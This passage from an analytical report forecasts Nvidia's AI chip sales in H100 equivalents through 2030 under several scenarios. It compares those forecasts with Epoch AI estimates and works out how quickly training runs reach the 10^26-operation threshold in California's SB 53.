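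If Kyber racks are a year late, Feynman is also a year late, because the roadmap puts it in those racks. Rubin Ultra's contribution to AI compute does not change, since Nvidia can put the same dies into Oberon racks.

In the supply-limited case, Feynman ships on time but the number of packages grows by only 10% a year after 2027. SK Hynix's plan to expand its memory capacity by about 15% a year makes this plausible, particularly because newer HBM needs more silicon per stack.

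| Millions of H100 equivalents | On schedule | New racks a year late | Supply-limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added in 2027 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Added in 2028 | 88 | 88 | 77 |
| Added in 2029 | 138 | 110 | 106 |
| Added in 2030 | 206 | 172 | 141 |
| Total sold by the end of 2030 | 508 | 446 | 401 |

These totals are approximate, and they include chips that customers will have retired or not yet installed.

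In the on-schedule case, if Feynman uses no more power per package than Rubin, the chips sold from 2027 through 2030 would need about 130 gigawatts, including 44 gigawatts for those sold in 2030. By comparison, OpenAI's existing and planned commitments for Nvidia systems total about 12 gigawatts. Huang puts the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $60 billion, so the 2030 installations would cost about $2.7 trillion.

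That is within Nvidia's own forecast, if the forecast is for yearly spending. Dafinchi's *NVDA (2026 - Q2)* summarizes the August 2025 version as a "$3 to $4 trillion AI infrastructure build-out by the end of the decade", which sounds like a total for several years. In November 2025, Nvidia gave the same range as a yearly figure. The yearly reading fits better with Nvidia's expectation that the five largest cloud companies will invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027.

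### Which assumption matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the on-schedule case, Nvidia adds 477 million H100 equivalents from 2027 through 2030.

| Change | Added, 2027–2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Feynman a year late | 415 million | −13% |
| Feynman no faster than Rubin | 381 million | −20% |
| Feynman 3.5 times as fast as Rubin | 862 million | +81% |
| No growth in packages after 2027 | 309 million | −35% |
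| 50% growth in packages each year after 2027 | 705 million | +48% |

A late chip costs relatively little because Nvidia keeps selling the previous one, as it did during the Blackwell delay.

Feynman's speed has the largest effect in the table, mostly on the upside. A 3.5-fold gain would match the FP8 gain from Blackwell to Rubin. That gain came partly from wider 8-bit circuits and partly from higher power use, reportedly 60% to 90% more per GPU. If Feynman also used much more power, a site with a fixed electricity supply could run fewer of them, which would offset part of the gain.

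Package growth matters whether it is higher or lower than assumed, and the roadmap provides less information about it than about any other assumption. Using the wrong number format would cause a bigger error than any of these changes. Measuring Rubin and Feynman in sparse FP4 but the H100 in FP8 would nearly triple the total.

### Comparison with other forecasts

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a range of 2.7 to 4.1. In the on-schedule case, Nvidia's cumulative sales grow 2.5-fold in 2027 but only 1.7-fold in 2030. If they instead grew 3.3-fold a year from the end of 2026, they would reach about 3.7 billion H100 equivalents by the end of 2030, seven times the on-schedule figure.

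Growth will probably slow somewhat. The earlier trend began when AI chips were a small part of the industry's output, so Nvidia could grow by taking wafers, memory and packaging capacity from other uses. It now has to wait for new factories. Growth also seems to have been below the trend in 2026, when Nvidia's total compute rose about 2.6-fold on the estimates here. But that year's sales were mostly Blackwell, and the switch to Rubin should keep growth almost as high in 2027, despite much slower growth in the number of packages.

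Forecasts of Nvidia's total sales have usually been too low. S&P Global reported in September 2025 that analysts expected data-center revenue of $253.8 billion in fiscal 2027. Nvidia passed that amount in the first three quarters, and the full year should be about 55% above it. The October 2023 roadmap listed release dates but no volumes, so it didn't help analysts forecast sales.

Forecasts for a new chip's first year can be too high, as Nomura's earlier Rubin estimate for 2026 was. A dollar spent on Blackwell buys only a little more than half as much FP8 performance as a dollar spent on Rubin, so Nvidia could meet its revenue forecast and still add less computing power than expected if customers had to take more Blackwell chips.

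Nomura's forecast of more NVL72 racks in 2027 depends heavily on SpaceX, which plans to increase its computing capacity from about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to more than 13 a year later, according to EconoTimes. That increase of roughly 10 gigawatts is about half of what Nvidia would sell in 2027 under this forecast. If SpaceX fell behind, other customers would probably want the chips, but they might not have enough powered buildings ready for them.

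Amazon's order fits more easily within the 8 million packages a year assumed for 2027. Kress said in August that Amazon would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over about two years. That is about 1 million a year, or an eighth of the assumed output.

### Other chips and old GPUs

The totals above cover only Nvidia, which has a 60% share. If that share stayed the same, Nvidia's 508 million H100 equivalents would imply about 850 million worldwide by the end of 2030. Google and Amazon provide most of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that two data centers built for Anthropic had 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in January 2026, perhaps half of all those deployed. That would put the total at 2.6 million chips, equal to roughly 1.7 million H100s at about 1.3 petaflops per chip in FP8.

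A lower market share for Nvidia would not necessarily mean less AI compute worldwide. Many competing chips need the same TSMC wafers and HBM, so wafers that Nvidia loses may be used for Google or Amazon chips instead. The world total would then depend on which design provides more compute per wafer. Chips made with other suppliers' capacity would add to the total.

Retiring old GPUs has a small effect because sales are growing so quickly. Epoch AI puts a chip's typical life at three to six years. With a three-year life, everything Nvidia sold through 2027 would be retired by the end of 2030, but that is only 15% of its total in the on-schedule case. With a six-year life, the loss would be at most about 2%. Epoch AI makes the same point about the existing stock, most of which shipped in the previous two years.

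The delay between sale and use is about as important. Epoch AI assumes a one-quarter delay, which reduces its estimate for the end of 2025 from 20 million H100 equivalents sold to 16 million in operation. The same delay at the end of 2030 would leave at least 50 million of Nvidia's 508 million not yet in operation.

World totals are also a poor guide to the size of the largest training runs. Epoch AI's researcher estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, a quarter of the operating total. They also needed part of that capacity to serve their users.

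### When a training run crosses 10^26 operations

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. California's SB 53, for example, sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 operations. The roadmap helps show how quickly such a threshold can become easy to reach.

In March 2025, Nvidia gave the first Rubin rack a speed of 1.2 exaflops in FP8. Suppose that a training run achieves 40% of that peak:

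10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2,400 rack-days

A company with 100 racks could therefore finish the run in 24 days, or in 23 at the 1.26 exaflops of the rack now shipping. Those racks would draw roughly 18 to 25 megawatts, a small fraction of the power at the largest AI sites. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that a GPU-hour costs an owner $3.57. At that rate, the run would cost about $15 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. The 1,000 racks that Nvidia ships in a month could finish it in less than two and a half days.

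In 16-bit formats, the same run would take about 10,000 rack-days. Switching to shorter formats therefore makes it easier for laboratories to cross a threshold that counts operations regardless of precision, even if they buy no new chips. Using the headline 3.6 exaflops would give about 800 rack-days, or 23 days for a company with 35 racks, but the company would really need about 66 days.
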